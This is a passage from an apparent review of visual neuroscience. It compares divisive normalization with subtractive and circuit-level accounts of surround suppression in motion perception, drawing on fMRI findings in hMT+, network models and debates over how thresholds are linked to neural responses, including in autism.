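Masking is more plausible than a literal change of criterion. Trials with different contrasts came in random order, so observers would have had to decide how much evidence to demand after seeing each grating's contrast. But Schallmo and colleagues cite evidence that masking contributes to spatial suppression itself. If masking grows with the size of a high-contrast grating, it causes some of the rise in thresholds that is attributed to division in the model, and using the same criterion for all sizes would hide this.

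The normalization model uses a single criterion for all three sizes at each contrast, so the criterion cancels out of the size index and the formula alone produces the reversal. Explaining how thresholds compare across contrasts can require a different criterion for each contrast. Tadin and Lappin's subtractive models needed only one, though their lowest contrast was 9 percent. The normalization model does not always need two either, since the version for the lorazepam experiment uses 775 at both contrasts.

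### Responses in hMT+

The model derives each threshold from a predicted neural response, so brain imaging can check that prediction. Schallmo and colleagues scanned the same ten people with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They first located the small patches of cortex that respond to the centre of the display. Then they alternated ten seconds of 1-degree gratings with ten seconds of 2-degree or 12-degree gratings. The centre always contained a grating, so any change in the patches' response should reflect the surround.

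They found suitable patches of hMT+ in eight of the ten people. As gratings grew, responses there rose at 3 percent contrast and fell at 98 percent (p = 0.020), consistent with both the thresholds and the model. However, the inhibition account predicts the same pattern, because it also assumes that people need longer to perceive motion when motion-selective neurons respond less. The result supports this shared assumption about responses and thresholds but doesn't show which mechanism lowers the responses.

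The comparison is also indirect. The gratings in the scanner lasted 400 milliseconds, several times longer than most duration thresholds, and participants did a colour and shape task at the centre of the screen instead of judging motion.

An earlier study found a similar interaction but a less exact match between thresholds and MT responses. Turkozer, Pamir and Boyaci (2016), in *Contrast Affects fMRI Activity in Middle Temporal Cortex Related to Center–Surround Interaction*, measured thresholds in five people and scanned six, with three people doing both. At 65 percent contrast, thresholds rose with size while MT responses showed no reliable change. At 2 percent, thresholds stayed the same while MT responses rose. Contrast changed the effect of size in the expected direction in both experiments, but thresholds and MT responses did not match at either contrast.

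Turkozer and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to the imaging signal, which need not be proportional to neural activity, and to differences between the two procedures. They also suggest that their gratings' abrupt onset raised the effective contrast towards the level at which summation turns into suppression. Even so, they conclude that MT may not be the direct cause of the effect.

Turkozer and colleagues also found that raising the contrast increased MT's response to a 1-degree grating but made no significant difference to its response to a 5-degree one. They describe this levelling-off as saturation and suggest it as another possible reason for the mismatch with behaviour. The result also fits normalization. In the 2018 model, going from 3 to 98 percent contrast more than triples the response to the smallest grating but raises the response to the largest by only about a fifth,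 because a large grating already drives S well above σ at low contrast.

In *Distinct patterns of surround modulation in V1 and hMT+*, Er, Pamir and Boyaci (2020) used gratings 1.67 and 8.05 degrees across, placed away from the centre of gaze. As size increased, responses in hMT+ rose at 2 percent contrast and stayed the same or fell at 99 percent. This pattern is closer to that of the thresholds, and they report that the normalization model predicted it.

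### Adding attention to the model

In *hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression*, Kınıklıoğlu and Boyaci (2025) restored the attention part of Reynolds and Heeger's model. Ten people judged the motion of a central grating 1.5 degrees across, surrounded by a ring-shaped grating that extended from 2.8 to 12 degrees. Both gratings had 98 percent contrast. In the narrow-attention condition, participants attended only to the centre. In the wide-attention condition, they also had to say whether the centre and the ring had moved in the same direction, which encouraged them to spread their attention.

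When the two gratings moved in the same direction, the ring raised thresholds for the centre, and it raised them more with wide attention. When they moved in opposite directions, the ring had no reliable effect under either attention condition. Responses in hMT+ followed the same pattern.

In the model, an attention field, M, multiplies the excitatory drive:

R = (E × M) / (S + σ)

The suppressive drive, S, now pools E × M, so attention affects both the numerator and the denominator. A wide attention field increases the ring's contribution to S but adds little to the numerator at the centre, so the response to the centre falls.

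Normalization could therefore explain why a task can change thresholds when the stimulus stays the same. In this experiment, though, attention changed only the strength of suppression. Taylor and Kizel found that the task could turn suppression into summation, which is harder to explain.

Kınıklıoğlu and Boyaci also improved on the hand-set values of 2018 by fitting the model to average hMT+ responses. The fitted model then predicted the thresholds qualitatively. Its excitatory and suppressive pooling widths were 3.7 and 40.7, close to the averages of 4.5 and 36.3 from earlier work. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because the earlier values come from models of human data, not new measurements of receptive fields, and those models drew on monkey research.

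A check by Kınıklıoğlu and Boyaci shows how flexible the model is. They shuffled the responses 1,000 times, which should destroy any real pattern, and refitted the model each time. The average squared error was 0.02 for shuffled responses and 0.01 for the real ones, and the difference was not significant. The shuffled fits did give implausible values, including a wider attention field for the narrow-attention condition. When the researchers required the wide-attention field to be the wider one, the error for shuffled responses rose to 0.07, and the model fitted the real responses significantly better than the shuffled ones. Without that restriction, which comes from the design of the task, the quality of the fit is therefore little evidence for the model. The experiment also did not test the reversal, because every grating had high contrast.

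### Disagreement about early visual cortex

If early visual cortex already responds less to large gratings, hMT+ may simply receive a weaker signal. The 2018 formula would then summarise the work of several stages and would not describe a division that takes place in hMT+. The imaging studies agree fairly well about hMT+ but disagree about these earlier areas:

| Study | Early visual cortex | hMT+ |
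|---|---|---|
| Turkozer and colleagues | Not measured | Rises with size at low contrast; no reliable change at high |
| Schallmo and colleagues | No change or a slight fall with size at low contrast; falls at high | Rises at low contrast; falls at high |
| Er and colleagues | V1 rises with size at both contrasts | Rises at low contrast; unchanged or falls at high |
| Kınıklıoğlu and Boyaci | V1 falls reliably only with wide attention and a ring moving the same way | Falls when the ring moves the same way, and more with wide attention |

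At high contrast, Schallmo and colleagues (2018) found strong suppression in early visual cortex and concluded that hMT+ might inherit some of its suppression from there. Er and colleagues (2020) instead found that V1 responded more to larger gratings at high contrast, and concluded that the effect probably originates in hMT+. If V1 sends a stronger signal while hMT+ responds less, inheritance from V1 is a poor explanation for the suppression in hMT+.

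The position of the gratings may account for some of the difference. Schallmo and colleagues studied the centre of gaze, where V1 and the two areas next to it meet and are hard to separate in a scanner. Turkozer and colleagues left V1 out for this reason, and Er and colleagues avoided the centre of gaze. Receptive fields in V1 are also so small that a patch of cortex chosen for a small grating could contain neurons whose receptive fields cover only the grating's edge or miss it entirely. Enlarging the grating would stimulate those neurons directly, and their extra activity could mask suppression in their neighbours.

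The 2025 attention study does not settle the matter. Responses in both hMT+ and V1 tended to show more suppression under wide attention, but only the hMT+ result (p = 0.018), not the V1 result (p = 0.044), met the stricter cutoff of 0.025 that the researchers used to allow for multiple tests. The small gap between these p-values is weak evidence that the two areas differ, and Kınıklıoğlu and Boyaci say they cannot rule out a role for V1.

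More recent evidence favours a difference between V1 and hMT+. Kiniklioglu, Pitcher and Kaiser (2025), in *Distinct Mechanisms of Surround Modulation for Dynamic Natural Scenes*, scanned 19 people as they watched moving scenes in a small central window, with or without another scene around it. The surrounding scene increased V1's response to the centre in every condition and reduced hMT+'s response, especially when both scenes moved in the same direction. Natural scenes differ greatly from gratings, but the result matches the 2020 pattern at high contrast.

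Er and colleagues report that normalization predicted their responses in both V1 and hMT+. This shows that, given suitable parameter values, the same formula can produce responses that rise with stimulus size in one area and fall in another. The result would be stronger if independent measurements of receptive fields had first fixed the pooling widths. If researchers can choose the widths to suit each area, division is compatible with either a rise or a fall in V1.

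## The case that inhibition and excitation together carry out the division

If one formula can describe responses that rise with size in V1 and fall with size in hMT+, we cannot tell from the formula what the neurons in either area are doing. Some theorists therefore treat inhibition and division as compatible. They think circuits of excitatory and inhibitory neurons carry out the division, and that the two camps have been describing one process in different terms.

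The view that inhibition and excitation together carry out the division is hard to dispute when stated this loosely. It becomes more interesting when someone specifies a circuit, because inhibition can rise in one circuit and fall in another even when their responses are very similar.

### Levels of explanation

The usual terms for this come from David Marr's book *Vision* (1982), which separates what a system computes and why (the computational level) from the steps it follows (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry them out (the implementational level). A cash register, one of Marr's examples, computes sums. It can do so in decimal or binary and can be built from gears or transistors, so finding gears inside it is no evidence against the claim that it adds.

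In these terms, the normalization formula, including the 2018 version that Schallmo and colleagues used, belongs at the computational level. Whether suppression comes from added inhibition or lost excitation is a question about implementation.

### How extra drive to inhibitory cells can lower inhibition

The best-known evidence that surround suppression involves a loss of excitation comes from V1 in anaesthetised cats. Ozeki, Finn and colleagues (2009) recorded from inside neurons and estimated how much excitation and inhibition each one received, in *Inhibitory Stabilization of the Cortical Network Underlies Visual Surround Suppression*. In 34 surround-suppressed cells, extending a grating into the surround cut excitation by 51 percent on average and inhibition by 38 percent. The fall in a cell's voltage correlated strongly with its loss of excitation (0.80) but hardly at all with its change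 in inhibition (0.08).

The lost excitation seemed to come from other cortical neurons rather than from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Under similar stimuli, the surround reduced thalamic responses by only 20 percent, but it reduced excitation by 48 percent in the cortical cells that receive much of the thalamic input. Yet the long-range connections that carry surround signals within the cortex are mostly excitatory, so it was unclear how activating them could reduce both excitation and inhibition.

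Ozeki and colleagues explain this with an inhibition-stabilized network, in which excitatory neurons excite one another so strongly that their activity would grow uncontrollably if inhibition stayed fixed. Inhibition keeps the network stable by increasing whenever excitation rises.

Two linear equations are enough to show the effect. Let x be the activity of the excitatory population and y that of the inhibitory population, and let p and q be the inputs they receive from outside. With the connection strengths from one of the simulations, activity settles where:

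x = 2x − 4y + p

y = 5x − 7y + q

Solving the pair gives:

x = (2p − q) / 3

y = (5p − q) / 12

Suppose a small grating supplies p = 24 and q = 12. Then x = 12 and y = 9. Enlarging the grating raises q to 24 if we assume, for simplicity, that the surround excites only the inhibitory cells. Both x and y then settle at 8. The inhibitory cells receive 12 more units from the surround but lose 20 because the excitatory cells are less active. They also inhibit one another less, which adds 7, so their activity falls by 1 unit despite the extra drive.

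Whether this happens depends on w, the strength of the excitatory population's effect on itself, which is 2 here. By the first equation, if p stays constant, the change in y equals (w − 1)/4 times the change in x. The two populations therefore rise and fall together when w is greater than 1, but when w is less than 1 they move in opposite directions, as in the ordinary picture of lateral inhibition. With w = 0.5, the same surround would lower x by 2 and raise y by 0.25.

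But inhibition rises at first. In the simulation, the time constant is 60 milliseconds for excitatory activity and 12 milliseconds for inhibitory activity. In the example above, these values make y rise from 9 to about 10.3 within 5 milliseconds and stay above 9 until about 37 milliseconds. Ozeki and colleagues looked for such a brief rise in the six cells whose recordings were stable enough, and found one in each, lasting 30 to 50 milliseconds.

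This matters for the motion task because gratings near threshold last about that long. The timings don't transfer directly, because neural responses outlast such short flashes and the cat experiment added the surround half a second after the centre. Still, observers might be judging motion partly from activity while inhibition is raised, even if lost excitation explains the response to a grating that stays on.

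The equations also show that a size index is a poor measure of inhibition in a network like this, because the effect of stronger inhibition on the index depends on which connections change. If every inhibitory connection became a quarter stronger, turning the 4 into 5 and the 7 into 8.75, excitatory activity would fall to 11.4 for the small grating and 7.5 for the large one. But the surround would remove 34 percent of the response instead of 33 percent, so if thresholds are inversely proportional to responses, the size index would move only from −0.176 to −0.184. Strengthening only the inhibitory connections onto excitatory cells would raise suppression to 45 percent.

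This network subtracts the surround's input in the solution for x rather than dividing. Because contrast also scales p and q together, the network cannot turn suppression into summation at low contrast.

### The stabilized supralinear network

Adding one property of real neurons makes the reversal possible. In cat V1, a neuron's firing rate grows faster than in proportion to its voltage, roughly as the voltage raised to a power between 2 and 5. Ahmadian, Rubin and Miller (2013), in *Analysis of the stabilized supralinear network*, study networks whose neurons all have such a curve:

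firing rate = k · (net input)ⁿ, with n greater than 1

A neuron's net input is the input from the stimulus and from excitatory neurons, minus the input from inhibitory neurons. If the net input is negative, the neuron does not fire.

If a neuron's response curve gets steeper as its input grows, the same synapse has more effect when the neuron is already active. When the stimulus is faint, neurons barely influence one another and respond mostly to the stimulus. As the stimulus gets stronger, the connections become more effective, until excitatory activity would grow uncontrollably without inhibition. If feedback inhibition is strong and fast enough, the network stabilizes, and the input that neurons receive from one another cancels most of the input from the stimulus.

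A small example with n = 2 and k = 1 shows the consequence for size. Let c be contrast, and let g and h be the shares of the stimulus that reach the excitatory and inhibitory populations:

x = (x − y + cg)²

y = (2x − y + ch)²

For a small grating, take g = 1 and h = 0.5. A large grating sends more to both populations, but adds more for the inhibitory one, so take g = h = 1.2. The network then settles at these values:

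| Contrast (c) | Grating | Excitatory activity (x) | Inhibitory activity (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Small | 0.0114 | 0.0046 |
| 0.1 | Large | 0.0136 | 0.0170 |
| 10 | Small | 6.2 | 13.7 |
| 10 | Large | 2.1 | 12.7 |

Enlarging the grating raises the excitatory response by about a fifth at low contrast and cuts it by two thirds at high contrast. At high contrast, it also makes the inhibitory population slightly less active, as in the cat recordings. The wiring is the same at every contrast, and each neuron only adds and subtracts its inputs, without dividing them, before the curve is applied.

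The detailed V1 model in *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli* behaves similarly. Its excitatory and inhibitory cells both show surround suppression, though it is stronger in the excitatory cells. The suppression is weak or absent at low contrast and grows as contrast increases.

Saying that this network implements the normalization formula would be too strong, because Ahmadian and colleagues use "normalization" for a pattern of responses, in which the response to two stimuli together is less than the sum of the separate responses and can be closer to their average. With some connection strengths, the network's excitatory firing also peaks and then declines as contrast rises. The simple formula, R = E / (S + σ), cannot produce this decline if both drives are proportional to contrast, because the response can then only rise towards a ceiling.

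### A test with direction in area MT

In this theory, connections in the network weaken with distance, which can be the distance between neurons' positions or between their preferred directions of motion. A stimulus containing a wider range of directions should therefore act like a larger grating, raising responses at low contrast and lowering them at high contrast.

Liu, Miller and Pack (2018), in *A Unifying Motif for Spatial and Directional Surround Suppression*, tested this in macaque MT with a stimulus whose spread of directions they could vary. MT neurons integrated across directions at low contrast, and the same stimuli suppressed them at high contrast, as the network predicts. Altering inhibition locally with drugs changed firing rates but not the strength of surround suppression.

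Predicting the direction result is impressive because it extends a theory built on V1 to another area and another stimulus dimension. But the result doesn't favour the network over the formula. A normalization model makes the same prediction if its suppressive drive pools over a wider range of directions than its excitatory drive, for the same reason that it predicts the reversal with size.

### Division as a steady state

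Other theorists start from the formula and ask which circuit would settle on it. Malo, Esteve-Taboada and Bertalmío (2019), in *Divisive Normalization from Wilson-Cowan Dynamics*, use the Wilson-Cowan equations, a standard description of interacting neural populations from the early 1970s. In their version, an input e raises a neuron's activity x, while decay and the activity of neighbouring neurons reduce it. For a single neuron that inhibits itself:

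rate of change of x = e − αx − w·f(x)

Here α sets the decay, w is the strength of the inhibition, and f is a curve that levels off. Activity stops changing when e = αx + w·f(x). The normalization formula for the same neuron is x = ke / (b + he), where k scales the response, b is the constant and h is the weight of the suppressive drive. Turned around to give the input, it becomes e = bx / (k − hx). If α = b/k, the two expressions for e agree when:

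h = k²·w·f(x) / [x·(bx + k·w·f(x))]

A subtractive circuit can therefore settle on exactly the value that the division gives. But because h depends on x, the weight in the formula has to change with the stimulus even though the wiring stays fixed. Malo and colleagues find the same for whole populations and regard it as a strength. Researchers fitting normalization to contrast perception had needed to adjust its weights by hand to stop coarse background patterns from suppressing responses to fine ones too much. The derivation produces weights with the structure that those adjustments had introduced, but it does not justify the fixed pooling widths of the usual models of motion thresholds.

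A circuit developed by David Heeger, who also helped to develop the normalization model, divides without that complication. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, describe excitatory neurons that amplify their own activity and inhibitory neurons that turn the amplification down. In the simplest case, with x and y now standing for the two neurons' voltages relative to threshold and z for the input from the stimulus, which is positive here:

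rate of change of x ∝ −x + z + (1 − √y)·x

rate of change of y ∝ −y + σ² + the weighted sum of x²y over the pool

When x stops changing, the first equation reduces to x = z/√y, so x²y equals z² for every neuron in the pool. Putting this into the second equation gives y = σ² + the weighted sum of z². The excitatory neuron's firing rate is x², so it settles at:

firing rate = z² / (σ² + weighted sum of z² over the pool)

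This is divisive normalization, with z² as the excitatory drive, the weighted sum as the suppressive drive and σ² as the constant. The match is exact when each excitatory neuron feeds back only to itself, and approximate otherwise. Rawat and colleagues chose the form of the feedback to produce division, so the derivation shows that a plausible circuit can carry out normalization, but not that cortex does it this way.

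Suppose σ² = 0.01 and the centre contributes 0.04 to both z² and the pool. Then y = 0.05 and the firing rate is 0.8. If the surround adds 0.15 to the pool, y rises to 0.2 and the rate falls to 0.2. The excitation that the neuron feeds back to itself drops from 0.69 to 0.25 because an inhibitory neuron became more active.

### Interfering waves

These circuit models all explain suppression by the level at which activity settles. *Spatially distributed computation in cortical circuits* (Gepshtein, Pawar and colleagues, 2022) instead explains it by waves. Its model is a chain of linked pairs, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory cell. Stimulating one pair produces a wave of raised and lowered activity that fades along the chain. A larger stimulus starts waves in many places, and they strengthen one another where peaks coincide and cancel where a peak meets a trough.

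The group found some support for such ripples in people. Two observers looked for a faint line between two patches of stripes, and their sensitivity rose and fell with the line's distance from the patches. The spacing of these rises and falls did not vary systematically with the spacing of the stripes, which is the expected result if the circuit sets it. An earlier paper, *Interference of Neural Waves in Distributed Inhibition-stabilized Networks* (2014), had suggested that interference might also account for contrast normalization and centre-surround effects.

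To model duration thresholds, Gepshtein and colleagues consider how responses interact over time rather than across space. Each moment of stimulation sets off an oscillation that dies away, and the oscillations from successive moments add up or cancel, so showing a stimulus for longer can make it less visible. In simulations where most of the input went to the excitatory cell, the duration threshold fell steadily as contrast rose. When more of the input went to the inhibitory cell, the threshold fell, then rose, then fell again. If larger stimuli bring in more inhibition, these two curves resemble the human data for small and large patterns, respectively.

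The simulation used a single excitatory-inhibitory pair, which has no spatial extent, so it did not include stimulus size. Its threshold was the duration at which a stimulus becomes just visible, whereas observers in the motion task have to report a direction. For now, the model is a suggestion that timing might matter, and it has not been fitted in detail to the size and contrast experiment. It may be most useful as a reminder that a steady state is an odd assumption for a 30-millisecond flash.

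### Which circuit, and which cause?

If excitation and inhibition together carry out the division, the old dispute turns into a narrower one about circuits. The candidates differ both in how closely they match the formula and in what their inhibitory cells do:

| Circuit | Match to the division formula | Inhibitory activity once a strong surround has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear inhibition-stabilized network | None: the surround subtracts | Falls, after a brief rise |
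| Stabilized supralinear network | Approximate, under some conditions | Can fall at high contrast |
| Heeger's recurrent circuit | Exact in the simplest case | Rises |

Recordings from inhibitory cells should help to choose between these networks. Ozeki and colleagues cite a study that found surround suppression in inhibitory neurons, which fits the networks where inhibition falls. But cortex contains several kinds of inhibitory neuron, which may behave differently. One kind could become more active and reduce excitation while the others become less active along with the excitatory cells.

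The cat results don't settle the cause of suppression everywhere, either. Ozeki and colleagues' conclusion that V1 is inhibition-stabilized depends on the assumption that the surround does not simply reduce the excitation arriving from elsewhere in the cortex. They argue that such a reduction is unlikely, since a surround stimulus should excite the neurons it covers. In *Unifying model for three forms of contextual modulation*, Di Santo, Dipoppa and colleagues add feedback from higher visual areas to their circuit and conclude that recruited lateral inhibition explains only part of the suppression in the upper layers of visual cortex. Neither result comes from MT, where the behavioural effect probably arises.

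### Does a description that fits many circuits explain less?

If normalization is compatible with inhibition that rises, inhibition that falls and perhaps interfering waves, then learning that a brain area normalizes reveals little about how it works. It reveals even less if the weights can change with the stimulus. In the one-neuron formula above, setting h = k/x − b/e exactly fits any response x below ke/b to an input e. A theorist who could choose h separately for each stimulus could therefore describe almost any suppressed response as normalization.

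Defenders can reasonably reply that in most applications the weights stay fixed across stimuli, and the formula then rules out some results, such as a response that declines as contrast rises while both drives grow in proportion. Malo and colleagues let the weights vary, but they use fixed wiring to calculate how they vary. A law that holds for many mechanisms can also still be explanatory. Physicists don't fault the gas law for relating pressure, volume and temperature in both helium and nitrogen.

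Normalization may well explain why most people need longer to judge which way a large, high-contrast grating is moving. But a clinician can't use the formula to find out what has changed in a patient's cortex, however well it fits the thresholds, because different circuits could carry out the same division.

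## The case that thresholds cannot tell division from subtraction

Theories about how neural circuits carry out division are based on the assumption that the circuits do divide. Tzvetomir Tzvetanov, who models visual perception, argues that duration thresholds give no reason for this assumption, because a subtractive model fits them exactly as well as a divisive one.

### The exchange

In November 2018, Tzvetanov sent a manuscript to eLife, which had published Schallmo and colleagues' 2018 study. He objected that the study turned neural responses into thresholds with an equation that nobody had properly derived. He also argued that "divisive inhibition" and "subtractive inhibition" predict the same thresholds once a model has a sound decision stage. He repeats the second argument in the preprint *Suppression and facilitation of motion perception in humans with single motion stimulus*, where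 he counts about 10 to 12 variables in a complete model.

Tzvetanov quotes Schallmo and Murray as replying that his model "utilizes too many free parameters for our purposes". He answered that any model of this task needs those parameters, and that their own model has seven, which they had set by hand. He had fitted only four of his model's parameters to the study's six average thresholds and taken the rest from published data.

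eLife rejected the manuscript in January 2019. Tzvetanov (2023) has posted the decision letter, in which the editors allow that some of his modelling may be "more appropriate" than the original but do not find it novel enough. One editor complained that he was trying to explain "low dimensional psychophysics data with a very complex model". This is a fair complaint, but it also helps his case. If six numbers are too few to support a complex model, they are also too few to rule it out in favour of a simple one.

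Tzvetanov nevertheless concludes that inhibition causes spatial suppression, partly because he interprets the 2018 study's results with the sedative lorazepam in the opposite way to Schallmo and colleagues. The equivalence of the two models cannot support that conclusion, because both assume inhibition and differ only in how it acts.

### Writing a division as a subtraction

The equivalence does not depend on the details of Tzvetanov's model. Let c be contrast, and let E and S depend only on the size of the grating, so that contrast multiplies both drives:

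R = cE / (σ + cS)

Without suppression, S would be zero and the response would be cE/σ. Call the difference between that value and the actual response U. Then:

R = cE/σ − U

U = (cE/σ) · cS / (σ + cS)

This subtraction gives the same response as the division at every size and contrast. Conversely, any positive subtractive response E − kS equals E / (1 + Q) if Q = kS / (E − kS).

So far this is only algebra, like writing 12/4 as 12 − 9. It matters for the dispute only if U resembles the suppression a surround could supply. In some ways it does, since U grows with both size and contrast and disappears when S is zero. It also grows faster with contrast than the excitation does. If σ is 0.2 and S is close to 1, raising contrast from 3 to 98 percent multiplies the excitation by 33 and U by about 208. Tadin and Lappin's separate-gains model has a surround of this kind.

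U is also an unusual surround because it is proportional to the excitation it reduces. An ordinary subtractive surround subtracts the same amount however active the centre is. The two models make different predictions only if the theorist imposes a restriction such as requiring the subtracted amount to be independent of the centre's activity, which a single grating cannot test.

The divisive model depends on restrictions too. Schallmo and colleagues require both drives to be proportional to contrast and to pool over fixed widths. These restrictions make it possible for the model to fail, because division without them can fit almost any set of thresholds. But a subtractive model with looser restrictions might still match the restricted divisive model.

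### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Let s be the size of the grating in arbitrary units, and let the drives in the divisive model be:

E = 1 − exp(−s²)

S = 1 − exp(−s²/16)

With σ = 0.2, the response is cE / (0.2 + cS). The subtractive rival uses the same E but a narrower surround, S′:

R = aE − bS′

S′ = 1 − exp(−s²/3.62)

The strengths a and b are 5.60 and 4.77 at 98 percent contrast, and 0.160 and 0.0295 at 3 percent. The two models then give these responses:

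| Contrast | Size | Division | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| 98% | 2 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 98% | 12 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3% | 1 | 0.0940 | 0.0940 |
| 3% | 2 | 0.1425 | 0.1373 |
| 3% | 12 | 0.1304 | 0.1305 |

Both models produce the reversal. Increasing the size from 1 to 12 cuts the response by about two thirds at high contrast and raises it by more than a third at low contrast. Five of the six pairs agree to within a tenth of a percent, and the sixth differs by less than 4 percent. If thresholds are inversely proportional to responses, that difference would change a 50-millisecond threshold by about 2 milliseconds, which is less than the 12 milliseconds between frames on the screen in the first 2018 experiment.

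The subtractive model needs more assumptions to match the responses. Apart from the centre, which the models share, it has five chosen parameters and the divisive model has two. Its surround must also strengthen 162-fold between the two contrasts, while its centre strengthens 35-fold. One could reasonably prefer the divisive model for its simplicity, but not because it fits better. The comparison also favoured the divisive model, because it generated the responses that the subtractive model had to match.

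The models' predictions differ at size 4, which the imaginary experiment left out. At that size and high contrast, the divisive response is 1.20 and the subtractive response is 0.89. If both models predicted a threshold of 100 milliseconds at size 12, the divisive model would predict 69 milliseconds at size 4 and the subtractive model would predict 94, a gap large enough to measure.

But a threshold of 69 milliseconds would be evidence only against this particular surround. A defender of subtraction could reshape the surround to remove 4.40 units at size 4 instead of the 4.71 that S′ removes, and the two models would again make the same predictions. Testing more sizes helps only if something other than the thresholds limits the surround's shape.

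### From responses to thresholds

All of this assumes the linking rule, threshold = criterion / response. Tzvetanov calls it "a new construct whose origin and derivation is not clearly given". He traces it to Tadin and Lappin's subtractive models and to the 2012 ageing study by Betts, Sekuler and Bennett, so his objection applies to both subtractive and divisive accounts. Schallmo and colleagues defend the rule by citing those earlier models and monkey recordings in which behavioural thresholds closely followed the responses of MT neurons. The recordings are good evidence that stronger responses go with shorter thresholds, but weaker evidence that doubling the response halves the threshold.

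The right rule depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose that evidence for the correct direction builds up at a rate R while the grating is on, and that random noise joins it at every moment. After a time t, the average evidence is Rt, but the noise has a spread of n√t, where n is its strength. Accuracy depends on the ratio of the two, which is R√t/n. An observer who simply picks the direction with more evidence is right 80 percent of the time when this ratio is 0.84, so:

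threshold = 0.71 · n² / R²

If the noise enters only once, when the observer decides, the ratio becomes Rt/n and the threshold is 0.84 · n/R. Both camps use this rule, with 0.84n as the criterion. The rule is reasonable under this assumption about noise but wrong under another that is at least as common in decision models.

The choice of rule makes a big difference to the estimated neural response. Observers in the study by Arranz-Paraíso and colleagues needed to see the large grating for about 1.7 times as long as the small one. The usual rule implies that their neural response to the large grating was 42 percent weaker, while the squared rule implies that it was only 24 percent weaker.

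A sceptic might accept only that stronger responses give shorter thresholds. Thresholds would then indicate the order of the responses but not their sizes. Any two models that rank the six conditions in the same order could produce identical thresholds, if each had its own rule linking responses to thresholds.

The 2018 data require even more freedom than this. Observers needed to see the high-contrast 2-degree grating for at least as long as the low-contrast one, even though it produced a stronger response in hMT+, so Schallmo and colleagues used a different criterion for each contrast. If each contrast can have its own unknown rule, the thresholds show only how the three sizes rank at each contrast. Three sizes can be ranked in six ways, so the two contrasts together allow 36 possible outcomes. A subtractive model needs only a surround that is weak at low contrast and strong at high contrast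 to produce the observed outcome.

Tzvetanov criticizes Schallmo and colleagues for leaving contrast out of the neural part of their model and putting it into the criterion. This is only partly right, because contrast does set the strength of both drives. But the criterion can compensate for errors in how those drives depend on contrast, so comparing low- and high-contrast gratings does little to test the model.

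Tzvetanov's criticism of how Schallmo and colleagues measured the thresholds matters less. They combined leftward and rightward trials, but some observers are biased towards answering "left" or "right", and combining the trials makes these observers' thresholds look longer than they are. Tzvetanov calculates that a bias as large as the threshold would inflate the estimate by about 52 percent. But Schallmo and Murray expected biases of no more than 5 milliseconds, and a 5-millisecond bias would inflate the estimate of a 50-millisecond threshold by less than 1 percent. Tzvetanov also accepts that researchers can still fit models to the thresholds.

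### What six thresholds can fix

The argument about free parameters is partly about how to count them. The 2018 model has seven adjustable values, but two of them, the pooling widths for orientation, affect its predictions only through the constants that multiply the excitatory and suppressive drives. Every grating had vertical stripes, so the experiment does not test these widths separately.

They also trade off against other values. If a modeller doubles both σ and the constant in front of S, every response halves, and halving both criteria then restores every threshold. For these six conditions, the seven values therefore act as five: two spatial widths, two rescaled criteria, and the ratio of σ to the constant in front of S. A model with five effective values can fail to fit six thresholds, so it is less flexible than Tzvetanov's count suggests. But no amount of threshold data from these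 gratings could determine σ itself.

Tzvetanov's approach of fitting four values and borrowing the rest has an advantage over adjusting values by hand, because the fit can fail measurably. However, the four fitted values are only as accurate as the borrowed ones. If someone fits the divisive formula with a borrowed σ that is twice the true value, the fitted suppressive drive will be twice its true value and the fitted criteria will be half theirs. The formula will still fit the data as well as it would with the correct σ.

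Comparing groups is safer only if the true value is the same in both, so that the borrowed value is equally wrong for each. Clinical studies often test whether that value differs between groups.

### Three explanations of motion perception in autism

Research on autism shows how hard this is in practice. Researchers have proposed three different changes to explain how autistic people perform on the motion task, and all three are compatible with divisive normalization.

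The first proposal came after Foss-Feig and colleagues reported in 2013 that autistic people were better than others at judging the motion of high-contrast gratings of every size. The groups did not differ when the grating was small and faint. *A computational perspective on autism* (2015), by Rosenberg and colleagues, attributes the advantage to weaker normalization. Van de Cruys, Vanmarcke and colleagues (2018), in *Intact perceptual bias in autism contradicts the decreased normalization model*, set out the equation behind it:

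R = R₀ + R_max · (c·f)² / (c₅₀² + κ·(c·g)²)

R₀ is the neuron's spontaneous activity and R_max scales its response. The terms f and g measure how well the stimulus suits the neuron and its suppressive pool, and c₅₀ has the same role as σ. The new term, κ (kappa), sets how strongly the pool suppresses the neuron. It is normally 1, and Rosenberg and colleagues reduce it by 25 percent to model autism. When the grating is small and faint, c₅₀² makes up most of the denominator and κ has little effect, so the model predicts almost no difference between the groups.

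The second proposal responded to conflicting data. Park, Schauder and colleagues (2016) set out two rival hypotheses, a stronger neural response to contrast and larger receptive fields. *Larger Receptive Field Size as a Mechanism Underlying Atypical Motion Perception* tested both in 20 autistic children and adolescents and 20 non-autistic peers of similar age and IQ. The autistic group's thresholds matched the other group's in some conditions and were higher in others. Weaker normalization cannot explain this pattern, but a model with wider excitatory pooling could.

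Schallmo, Kolodny and colleagues (2020) made the third proposal in *Weaker neural suppression in autism*. They tested 28 autistic adults and 35 others. Overall thresholds did not differ reliably between the groups, but the autistic group's thresholds rose less as gratings grew (p = 0.003). In the scanner, the autistic group's hMT+ responses also fell less with size, while early visual cortex showed no reliable difference. They compared the two earlier proposals with a narrower field of top-down gain, a boost from higher brain areas that works like the attention field in Kınıklıoğlu and Boyaci's model, and concluded that only the narrower field matched the measured thresholds.

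The 2018 model shows why the proposals differ. The table below gives the effect of each change alone, for gratings of 98 percent contrast. The last row assumes a bell-shaped gain field, centred on the grating, that narrows from a width of 14 to 6, the values Schallmo and colleagues used in 2020.

| Change | Threshold at width 1 | Threshold at width 12 | Size index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressive drive 25% weaker | −23% | −25% | +0.01 |
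| Excitatory pooling 25% wider | +24% | +4% | +0.08 |
| Top-down field narrower | −17% | −41% | +0.15 |

Weakening the suppressive drive lowers both thresholds by nearly the same proportion, so it barely changes the size index. An experimenter relying on the index could conclude that normalization was intact when it had weakened by a quarter. The other two changes move the index towards zero, one by making small gratings harder to judge and the other by making large gratings easier to judge. This supports Tzvetanov's advice to interpret the thresholds themselves.

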